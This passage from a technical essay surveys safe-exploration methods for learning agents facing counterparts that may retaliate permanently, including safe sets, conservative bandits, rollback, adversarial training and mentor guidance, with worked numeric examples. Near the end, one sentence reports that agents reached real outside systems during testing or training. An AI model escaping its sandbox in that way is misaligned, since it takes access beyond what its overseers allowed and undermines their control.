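Other methods start from a small set of safe actions and extend it step by step. Suppose the agent can choose how hard to press its counterpart, from x = 0 to x = 1, and harm must not exceed 0.3. The designer assumes that harm has a slope of at most 1, so that raising the pressure by 0.1 adds no more than 0.1 to the harm. If the agent measures harm h at pressure x, it may then go as high as

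x + (0.3 − h)

At x = 0 the agent measures harm of 0.1, which permits it to try 0.2. At 0.2 it measures harm of 0.15, which permits 0.35. If harm kept rising in the same straight line, the next permitted levels would be about 0.46 and 0.55, and they would approach 0.8, where harm reaches the limit, without ever exceeding it.

Now suppose the counterpart does not retaliate until the agent crosses a red line at 0.30, and then becomes hostile for good. The agent crosses the line on its third trial, at 0.35, because the method assumes that retaliation rises gradually, and here it jumps. Smaller steps would not have helped, because at 0.29 the agent would have measured harm of about 0.17 and concluded that anything up to 0.42 was safe.

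Assuming a steeper slope helps only if the harm rises steeply without jumping, because no slope limit covers a true jump. If harm climbed by 0.8 between pressures of 0.30 and 0.31, a slope limit of 80 would cover it. The agent's first step could then be no larger than 0.0025, and it would need well over 100 trials to get near the line.

The designer cannot simply drop the assumption either. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) shows that once a safe set is as large as the current model allows, it can grow only if data from inside it reduce the uncertainty about what lies outside. This requires some form of continuity. Without it, the agent has to stay within the region known in advance to be safe. The two-action example is extreme because no action lies between hold and push, so a safe-set method that starts from hold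 never leaves it.

Even approximate prior knowledge about the counterpart would solve the problem. If the designer knows, from a treaty or from how the counterpart treated others, that the line is no lower than 0.25, capping the pressure at 0.25 is enough. Knowing that the counterpart always gives a warning first would also help, provided the agent counts the warning as harm. The designer should also know how long retaliation can take, because an agent that measures harm too early will underestimate it.

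Yang and colleagues' method, SEE, learns the safe set and the model together. It first finds the largest set of states and actions from which the agent can stay safe forever under every outcome the model still allows. The agent explores this set, and the method deletes from the model every outcome that contradicts the data or the slope limit. A more precise model allows a larger set, so the two steps alternate until neither the set nor the model improves. The final set may still be smaller than the truly safe set. In tests on classic control tasks, SEE converged within a few rounds without breaking any constraint.

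A counterpart with a long memory fits this model poorly. The environment must be deterministic, and all the punishers in the two-action example are. But the slope limit rules out a sudden switch from peace to hostility. The method also assumes that the agent can begin an experiment in any state, and nobody can return a real rival to a chosen mood.

### Exploring only from savings

A designer can also limit the agent's total loss instead of the harm from each action. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new content on its website but can never afford to fall more than 10 per cent below its current revenue. They require that after every round t,

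total payoff ≥ (1 − alpha) × mu_0 × t

where mu_0 is the average payoff of a familiar default action and alpha is the allowance, here 0.1. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, first works out which action an upper-confidence rule would choose. It takes that action only if the total would stay above the required level even with the lowest plausible payoff. Otherwise it plays the default, which builds up a surplus.

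In the two-action example, hold is the default and pays 0.6, so the total must stay above 0.54 a round. Suppose the agent treats 0 as the worst that a push could pay. It can first push in round t if

0.6(t − 1) ≥ 0.54t

which first holds at t = 10. Nine holds have earned 5.4 by then, exactly what the agent must have after ten rounds. As long as the worst case for push remains 0, the agent can afford one push in every ten rounds. Against the immediate punisher, this works as intended. UCB1 pushed 14 times in the first 100 rounds, and the conservative version could push at most ten times.

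Wu and colleagues' bound on the extra loss from this protection is proportional to 1/(alpha × mu_0), so halving the allowance doubles the bound. They also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can do much better. In a second version, for actions whose payoffs an adversary controls, halving the allowance quadruples the bound on the extra loss.

Both versions fail against the permanent punisher. The agent pushes in round 10, receives 0.9, and gets 0.1 in each of the remaining 990 rounds. Its running total is below the required level from round 13 onwards and ends at 105.3 instead of the guaranteed 540. The guarantee fails because hold stops yielding 0.6. Even the adversarial version assumes that the default has a fixed payoff, whatever happens to the other actions.

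If the designer had set hold's reward to 0.6 in advance, Conservative UCB wouldn't detect the failure. It would count 0.6 for every hold, including those in hostility, and the imaginary surplus would allow more pushes. Wu and colleagues also have a variant that estimates the default's average reward from experience, but it too assumes that the average never changes. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020), a later paper, similarly assumes that the default has a known, constant reward.

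The most general form of Wu and colleagues' requirement compares the agent's total with what the default would have earned in each round. Given the counterpart's actual moods, the default, hold, would have earned 105 over the whole game. The agent has to earn at least nine-tenths of that, or 94.5. It earned 105.3, so it passes, for the same reason that its external regret is low.

A cruder plan still works. Wu and colleagues mention that a company could keep its default until it had earned enough to meet its target whatever happened in the remaining time. In the example, the agent would hold for 900 rounds, earn 540, and then be free to do anything. If the designer knows that hostility pays 0.1, the agent can start pushing in round 882. It then earns 541.3 in total against the permanent punisher and 635.7 against the yielding counterpart. The plan meets the target against both, but it gains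 only 35.7 of the 300 available from the yielding counterpart. It also requires a game with a known end.

### Undoing a bad move

The method in *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) has two parts. The first estimates how reversible each action is by recording how often the agent returns to its earlier state within K steps, and subtracts a penalty from the reward of actions that seem hard to reverse. The second is a rollback, which returns the agent to its previous state if an action turns out much worse than expected.

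In a standard test, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. Agents using ordinary Q-learning, which explored at random, fell an average of 2.2 times per attempt, while those using the full method fell 0.004 times. Sorstkins and colleagues then tested the method's parts separately.

| Version | Average reward | Falls per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | −399.8 | 2.209 |
| Reversibility penalty only | −427.5 | 2.378 |
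| Rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 |
| Full method | −179.8 | 0.004 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from rollback, and the reversibility penalty alone made the agent perform slightly worse than ordinary Q-learning. The results therefore show how much being able to undo moves helps an agent, but they are only weak evidence that an agent can learn to avoid irreversible moves by itself.

The designer can restore the counterpart's memory along with everything else in a simulator, but not after deployment. Rollback would also come too late the first time an agent met the permanent punisher. The push yields 0.9, which looks better than expected, and the agent doesn't see a bad payoff until a round later. Going back one step from there returns it to a state that is already hostile.

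The choice of K also matters because the five-round punisher returns to peace six steps after a push. With K = 2, the best setting in the cliff test, the agent would classify the push as irreversible. A larger K would correct this, but the agent would have to wait longer before classifying each action.

### Training against an adversary

A designer can train the agent to cope with the worst disturbances it might face from outside, instead of limiting its moves. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced RH-UCRL, which trains an agent alongside an adversary that disturbs it. The agent plans using the dynamics most favourable to it that fit the data, while the adversary plans using those least favourable to the agent.

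Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, added a safety requirement. They give the example of a car merging into a busy lane, where an aggressive move may provoke another driver to block it. Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, looks for the policy that maximises

reward − lambda × max(0, b − safety)

against the adversary that makes this quantity smallest. The designer sets b, the required safety score, and makes lambda large, so that falling short is expensive.

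RHC-UCRL and RH-UCRL were tested on two standard control problems, with an adversary disturbing the motion. In the first, the agent must balance a pole on a cart and stay near the centre. RHC-UCRL reached nearly the maximum reward after about 4,000 episodes and kept its cost below the limit, while RH-UCRL persistently exceeded the limit after about 1,000 episodes. In the second, the agent must keep a pendulum upright. RH-UCRL earned more reward than RHC-UCRL but stayed in the unsafe range throughout the evaluation.

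Ganguly and colleagues prove that the total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average violation per episode tends to zero. Ganguly and colleagues leave a guarantee of zero violations to future work, and the agent may still break the limit many times. Their result therefore offers no protection against a counterpart that retaliates permanently after the first violation.

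The model also leaves out adversaries with long memories. The adversary reacts only to the current state, its reactions must be smooth, and the system resets after each episode. The learning algorithm also chooses the adversary's policy during training, which it could not do with a real rival. A designer could try to account for memory by treating the whole relationship as one long episode, but the bounds grow exponentially with episode length.

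Planning for the worst case also takes away the agent's reason to keep the peace, as it does with the zero-sum methods.

### Limiting the worst case in a game

Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, limit risk by considering what the counterpart wants. Their method, Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety, takes its name from the Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses its best reply. The agent starts with a prediction of the counterpart's next move and chooses the strategy that maximises

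w × (payoff if the prediction is right) + (1 − w) × (payoff if the counterpart makes its best reply)

on the condition that no move by the counterpart could reduce the agent's expected payoff below V − r. Here w is the agent's confidence in the prediction, V is the most it can guarantee itself against any opponent, and r is the amount it is willing to risk.

One example of the method uses a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors in which the players share some interests. With r = 1.5 and a prediction that the opponent will play rock, a cautious mixture of two moves earns 0.7 whether the opponent plays rock or its best reply. The boldest reply earns 1.5 if the opponent plays rock and −0.5 if it plays its best reply. The method switches to the bold reply when w reaches 0.6, because the possible gain of 0.8, weighted by w, then equals the possible loss of 1.2, weighted by 1 − w.

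In tests of 100 rounds, the agent needed 10 to 20 rounds to recognise a best-replying opponent and then did well against it. It took longer to recognise an opponent that watched for 50 rounds before exploiting what it had seen. Fifty successful rounds had raised the agent's confidence and the amount it was allowed to risk, so it kept taking risks after the opponent changed strategy. A counterpart that stays peaceful until provoked could mislead the agent in the same way.

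Damer and Gini warn that the safety condition alone has no effect when the opponent has a move that hurts the agent whatever the agent does. Hostility is such a move. Hold and push both guarantee the agent 0.1, so the condition permits constant pushing even with r = 0.

The best-reply term can still restrain the agent. Suppose a counterpart has the same payoffs as the learning counterpart from the test of agents, so that peace is its best reply as long as the agent pushes no more than a tenth of the time. If the agent predicts peace and w is below about 0.66, the method would have it push in one round out of ten and expect 0.63 a round, more than it earns by always holding. With a higher w, the agent would push in every round.

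The method works because it uses the counterpart's payoffs, which the designer has to know. But it treats each round as a separate game, so it cannot represent a counterpart that remembers earlier rounds. An agent that pushes at random in a tenth of rounds will provoke a counterpart that punishes permanently after ten rounds on average.

### What each method needs to know in advance

None of these methods lets an agent learn safely from its own payoffs that a counterpart never forgives. The designer has to account for that possibility, either by including it in the model or by limiting the agent's actions. Asking a mentor or modelling the counterpart may provide the missing information.

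| Method | What the designer must know or control | Does a counterpart with a long memory fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious policy as a fallback (SOOPER) | A safe policy; smooth, unchanging dynamics that the model considers plausible; resets between episodes | Only if the state records its memory and the model allows for lasting hostility |
| Growing safe set (SEE) | A safe starting point; a model that contains the truth; how fast outcomes can change; a free choice of starting state | Poorly, and not if it has a sudden red line |
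| Conservative UCB | A default action whose average payoff never changes | No, if it can make the default pay less |
| Hold until the target is safe | The length of the game and the lowest possible payoff | Yes, but the agent explores only near the end |
| Rollback | A way to restore the earlier state, including the counterpart's memory | Only in a simulator |
| RHC-UCRL | Smooth dynamics; an adversary that reacts only to the current state; control of it in training; resets | No |
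| Restricted Stackelberg response | Both sides' payoffs and a prediction of the counterpart's next move | No, because it considers one round at a time |

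## Learning about retaliation without provoking it

An agent that only holds never learns how its counterpart would respond to a push, but if it pushes, it may learn too late to benefit. The constraint methods leave the designer to supply this knowledge, which can come from a mentor who already knows how to deal with the counterpart, a model of the strategies the counterpart might be following, or practice in a simulation where a push harms nobody.

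### Asking before an unfamiliar move

Plaut and colleagues, who posed the choice between Heaven and Hell, escape it by giving the agent a mentor, a person or program that shows on request what it would do in the current situation. The agent starts with a set of candidate policies that includes the mentor's, and gives each candidate a weight. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The agent observes the situation and draws a proposed action at random, favouring actions that the heavier candidates recommend.
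2. It searches its memory for earlier unfamiliar situations in which it asked for help and the mentor took that same action.
3. If none of them is close to the current situation, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and stores the situation with the answer.
4. If one of them is close, the agent takes the proposed action without help.
5. In a small random share of rounds, the agent also asks the mentor in order to check the candidates, and cuts the weight of those that would have acted differently.

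Optimistic rules give an untried action the largest bonus, whereas this agent asks its mentor before taking one. The first time the agent proposes a push, its memory contains no push by the mentor, so it has to ask. If the mentor holds, the agent holds too. It never pushes on its own until the mentor has pushed in a similar situation.

Step 4 relies on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call *local generalisation*: what the mentor did in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. If the mentor's action in situation s' is used in situation s instead of the right one, the chance of avoiding irreparable harm changes by at most

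L × distance(s, s')

for some constant L. For example, a spot of 3 mm on an X-ray probably carries about the same cancer risk as a spot of 3.1 mm. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description of the two cases would have to place them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or the full description, but it must be able to measure how far a new situation is from the ones in its memory.

A counterpart with a red line can break this assumption. Suppose it tolerates four pushes in a row and retaliates after the fifth. A good mentor pushes after three pushes in a row but holds after four. If the agent treats those two situations as similar, it will copy the mentor's push after four pushes as well, and this fifth push will trigger retaliation.

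Plaut and colleagues prove that both the agent's regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the length of the game. If n numbers describe each situation, both grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives about 178 questions in a 1,000-round game for n = 1, and about 730 for n = 10. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that when n is large, the bounds are barely better than growth in proportion to the number of rounds, and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Starting the agent with past data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

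Their regret compares the agent's total with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so it includes losses from retaliation. Against the permanent punisher, one push in 1,000 rounds can cause nearly all the possible damage, even though the error rate is tiny. The proof therefore requires the total expected damage over the whole game to shrink as the game gets longer, whereas ordinary learning theory requires only the average per round to shrink.

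A mentor alone does not enable an agent to learn about retaliation without provoking it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. The agent can become independent only if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn from examples.

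The agent also copies the mentor's excess caution. It learns only from the mentor's answers and ignores its own payoffs, so if the mentor always holds, the agent forgoes 300 against the yielding counterpart and cannot discover this.

### Letting the mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which can outperform its mentor. It keeps a probability for every hypothesis about its environment and about the mentor's policy. At each step, it either hands control to the mentor or takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

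The probability of handing over depends on how much Mentee expects to learn. For each number of steps m, Mentee works out G_m, the amount by which it expects its beliefs to shift if the mentor acts for m steps. It then computes

min(1, eta × G_m / m)

where eta is a setting, and averages the results over all m. Half of the weight goes to a single step, a sixth to two steps and a twelfth to three. The average also includes values of G_m from the preceding steps, which makes it likelier that the mentor stays in control long enough to show something that takes several steps.

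Mentee has a finite amount to learn, so its probability of handing over to the mentor falls to zero. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor. Cohen and colleagues stress that only the exploration is safe. When Mentee acts for itself, a wrong belief can still lead it into disaster. In the two-action example, if Mentee believed the counterpart would yield with probability 0.7, it would push without consulting the mentor, because 0.7 is above the threshold of 0.625.

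Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 by 10 grid. Some squares held dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time, and others held traps that gave −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 6.7 per cent of steps and earned more reward than the mentor did. It also beat three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps. So an agent can learn to perform well from guidance that is safe but aimless. The experiment does not test how well a mentor can recognise traps, because this one had perfect knowledge of them.

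In Kosoy's delegative learning (2019), the agent takes an action in a given state only after it has seen the mentor take it there. According to Cohen and colleagues, the agent's regret stays finite in a fully visible world with a finite number of states, as long as the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. Plaut and colleagues add that the mentor must take only safe actions. In the two-action example, a suitable mentor would sometimes push the yielding counterpart but never the permanent punisher, so the mentor must already be able to tell them apart.

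### What the mentor has to know

A mentor who has never dealt with this kind of counterpart may push first in the agent's place, and the permanent punisher reacts the same way whoever pushes. If Mentee handed over 6.7 per cent of a 1,000-round game, the mentor would control 67 rounds. Even a mentor who pushed by mistake in only one round out of a hundred would have a 49 per cent chance of pushing at least once in those 67 rounds.

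The mentor doesn't always need to be able to name the counterpart's red lines. Cohen and colleagues argue that a mentor may fail to recognise a very dangerous sequence of actions as dangerous, yet never take it because it is complex and unfamiliar. For instance, an experienced negotiator may never have made a certain kind of public accusation and may be unable to say what would follow. An agent that explores only by letting the negotiator act won't try it. If the negotiator only vetoes the agent's proposals, the negotiator may fail to block the accusation. Cohen and colleagues still prefer a veto when the supervisor can reliably recognise risky actions as they arise, since it interferes least with an agent that is otherwise doing well.

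### Weighing several possible opponents

If the designer has no mentor, the agent can reason about what its counterpart might do. David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch modelled an opponent as a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states, a move for each state, and a rule for changing state in response to the other player. *IJCAI-95 Workshop on Adaptation and Learning in Multiagent Systems* (Sen, 1996) describes their method of inferring the automaton from the opponent's behaviour. An automaton needs two states, peaceful and hostile, to represent the permanent punisher, and six to represent the five-round punisher.

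While the agent holds, its record fits both of these machines as well as the yielding counterpart, which needs only one state. An agent that kept only the simplest model would therefore conclude that it could push safely.

*How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1998) describes an agent that accounts for the risk of provoking retaliation by keeping a probability distribution over models that fit the opponent's past behaviour. The agent looks ahead and scores each action by its long-run contribution to expected payoff and to knowledge of the opponent. If one of the models has a hostile state with no way out, the agent foresees the low payoffs that would follow from entering it and weights them by that model's probability.

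They tested their methods in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997), an agent that modelled its opponents did better than agents with fixed strategies and better than reinforcement learners, and adding exploration improved its results significantly. In the 1998 paper, lookahead exploration did better than other ways of exploring. *Exploration Strategies for Model-based Learning in Multi-agent Systems* (1999) gives a much longer account. These results come from a single game. The method can account for permanent retaliation only if its set of models includes an opponent that never forgives.

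Suppose the agent in the two-action example gives a probability of 0.3 to the permanent punisher and 0.7 to the yielding counterpart. It could always hold, or it could push at once and continue unless the counterpart retaliates. It might also be able to hold for 20 rounds until it learns the truth from elsewhere, such as news of how the counterpart treated another agent, and then choose. Over h rounds, the expected totals are

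hold: 0.6h

push at once: 0.7 × 0.9h + 0.3 × (0.9 + 0.1(h − 1)) = 0.66h + 0.24

wait for the truth: 0.6 × 20 + 0.81(h − 20) = 0.81h − 4.2

where 0.81 is the average payoff once the agent knows which counterpart it faces.

| Rounds the agent plans for | Hold | Push at once | Wait 20 rounds for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | – |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.8 | – |
| 30 | 18.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 |
| 100 | 60.0 | 66.2 | 76.8 |
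| 1,000 | 600.0 | 660.2 | 805.8 |

Planning further ahead reduces the advantage of pushing over holding from 0.3 a round to about 0.06, but never eliminates it at these odds. At even odds, an agent that looked three rounds ahead would push, but one that looked five rounds ahead would hold.

At 0.7, the agent holds for now only because it might learn the truth elsewhere. In a long game, even a small chance of this is enough. The agent loses 1.2 by waiting 20 rounds instead of pushing at once, but knowing the truth with 980 rounds left is worth about 147. If the agent pushes anyway when no news arrives, a chance of just under 1 per cent that news will come justifies the wait. With only 100 rounds to play, the chance has to be above 10 per cent.

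A push would also reveal the truth, but the agent could not use it in any later decision. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999) uses the classical definition of the value of information, which is the expected improvement in future decisions that the information brings. By this definition, what the push reveals has no value.

With a five-round punisher in place of the permanent one, again at a probability of 0.3, an agent that pushes regardless still expects 660, but one that stops when the counterpart retaliates expects about 809. The same discovery is therefore worth about 149. A count-based bonus for the first push would be the same size in both cases.

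### Counting the effect on the other side

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extend this way of valuing actions to games. For a lone agent, an action is worth its estimated payoff plus the value of what it teaches about the environment. In a game, the estimate must also account for how the action will influence the other players' later choices, and the information includes what the action reveals about their strategies. Retaliation is one such influence, so an agent that expects it would give the push a lower estimate before adding the value of information.

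They criticise optimistic exploration using a game in which both players always receive the same payoff and the penalty for a mismatch is a negative number, k.

| | A plays a0 | A plays a1 | A plays a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B plays b0 | 10 | 0 | k |
| B plays b1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B plays b2 | k | 0 | 10 |

The players do best if they agree on one of the corners that give 10, but if they aim for different corners, both receive the penalty. The middle pair of actions gives only 2 but carries no risk of the penalty. An optimistic learner playing as A assumes that B will aim for the same corner and keeps choosing a0. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier object that such methods "blindly pursue these equilibria at all costs".

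Persistence can still be worthwhile, because A's repeated choice of a0 may eventually draw B to b0. Suppose B chooses at random for 20 rounds and then switches to b0. With k = −10, a0 averages 0 a round during those 20 rounds, and A does better by persisting than by settling on the middle pair at once if the game lasts more than 25 rounds. With k = −100, a0 averages −30 a round, and persisting is better only if the game lasts more than 100 rounds. The optimistic learner makes the same choice regardless of k or the length of the game.

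Chalkiadakis and Boutilier accept that optimism may be justified if only the average reward over an endless game counts, since any finite loss then disappears from the average. This defence fails against the permanent punisher, whose retaliation lowers the average. In their experiments, the Bayesian method helped in games where the players' interests were identical. These results are evidence that taking the losses from exploration into account helps, but they don't show how well the method predicts a hostile reaction, because nobody in such games has a reason to retaliate.

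### Practising where nothing is at stake

In a simulation, an agent can safely explore with optimism, even if it pushes the permanent punisher in every game, because the designer can restore peace after each one. Trying everything is useful there because it ensures that the agent sees the consequences of a push before deployment. The designer must also transfer what the agent learned. If UCB1 restarts its counts at deployment, it will push by round two, however often it pushed in simulation.

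The agent learns how the simulated counterpart responds to being pushed. Suppose it practises only with the yielding counterpart, the immediate punisher and the five-round punisher. If it pushes until punished and then holds, it loses at most 2.7 against any of them, so it has good reason to adopt that strategy, but the same strategy loses 499.2 against the permanent punisher.

The mixture of simulated counterparts also acts as a prior belief, whether or not the designer meant it to. If every counterpart either yields or punishes permanently, and the agent can't tell which kind it has met, it learns to push when more than about 62 per cent of them yield and to hold when fewer do. A designer who included equal numbers of each for variety would therefore train the agent to hold, without any evidence about the real counterpart.

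Past data can make the simulation more realistic, but only if they include provocations, which years of peaceful dealings do not. The designer may instead find records of what happened when others provoked the same counterpart or similar ones. If seven similar counterparts, picked at random, all yielded when provoked, the designer could be 95 per cent confident that more than 62.5 per cent of such counterparts yield, which is enough to favour a push over holding for ever. But real records are rarely a random sample. People tend to provoke those they expect to yield, so the records will make counterparts look more forgiving than they are.

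The agent can also learn by watching others. *Implicit Imitation in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (1999) describes agents that observe a mentor with similar abilities to learn what their own actions would do in places they have not visited, which greatly sped up learning. To learn about retaliation this way, the agent also needs the counterpart to treat it and the mentor alike. For example, a rival may tolerate price cuts from a small shop but retaliate if a large chain makes them.

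Even an exact copy of the counterpart's program is a limited source of information. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025) study games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn how likely it is to choose each move. They prove that this does not help in any game where the simulated player's action can depend on the simulating player's. The result applies to players who choose their strategies knowing that they may be simulated. A copy is more useful when the counterpart's program is already fixed, because the designer can provoke the copy and observe its response.

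Practice also cannot cover everything. Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will meet new situations after deployment, and that models often behave unpredictably in them. Cohen and colleagues suggest an intermediate stage similar to childhood. Parents arrange a child's surroundings so that the child could break an arm but not a neck, and the child learns there which unknown dangers to leave alone. For an agent, this could mean dealing at first with real counterparts that have agreed in advance to forgive it.

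The designer must also check that the practice environment is isolated from the outside world, because in 2026 several laboratories reported that agents had reached real outside systems during testing or training.

### Which source to use first

If a mentor has experience with this particular counterpart, the designer should start by having the agent learn from that mentor. The agent then needs neither a correct list of possible opponents nor a realistic simulation, and it can ask the mentor about its first push before making it. The main drawback is the time this takes the mentor, so the designer should use simulation or past data to teach the agent everything unrelated to the counterpart's tendency to retaliate.

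Without such a mentor, the best choice is a model based on records of how this counterpart or similar ones responded to provocation. The designer should include an opponent that never stops punishing among the possibilities, even if the records contain none. The agent should hold off on provoking the counterpart while it still has a reasonable chance of learning more.

A simulation can improve the agent's skill and show how the agent reacts to counterparts with different tempers, but it provides no evidence about which temper the real counterpart has. A designer who has only a simulation therefore has to decide in advance whether the agent may push the counterpart at all.
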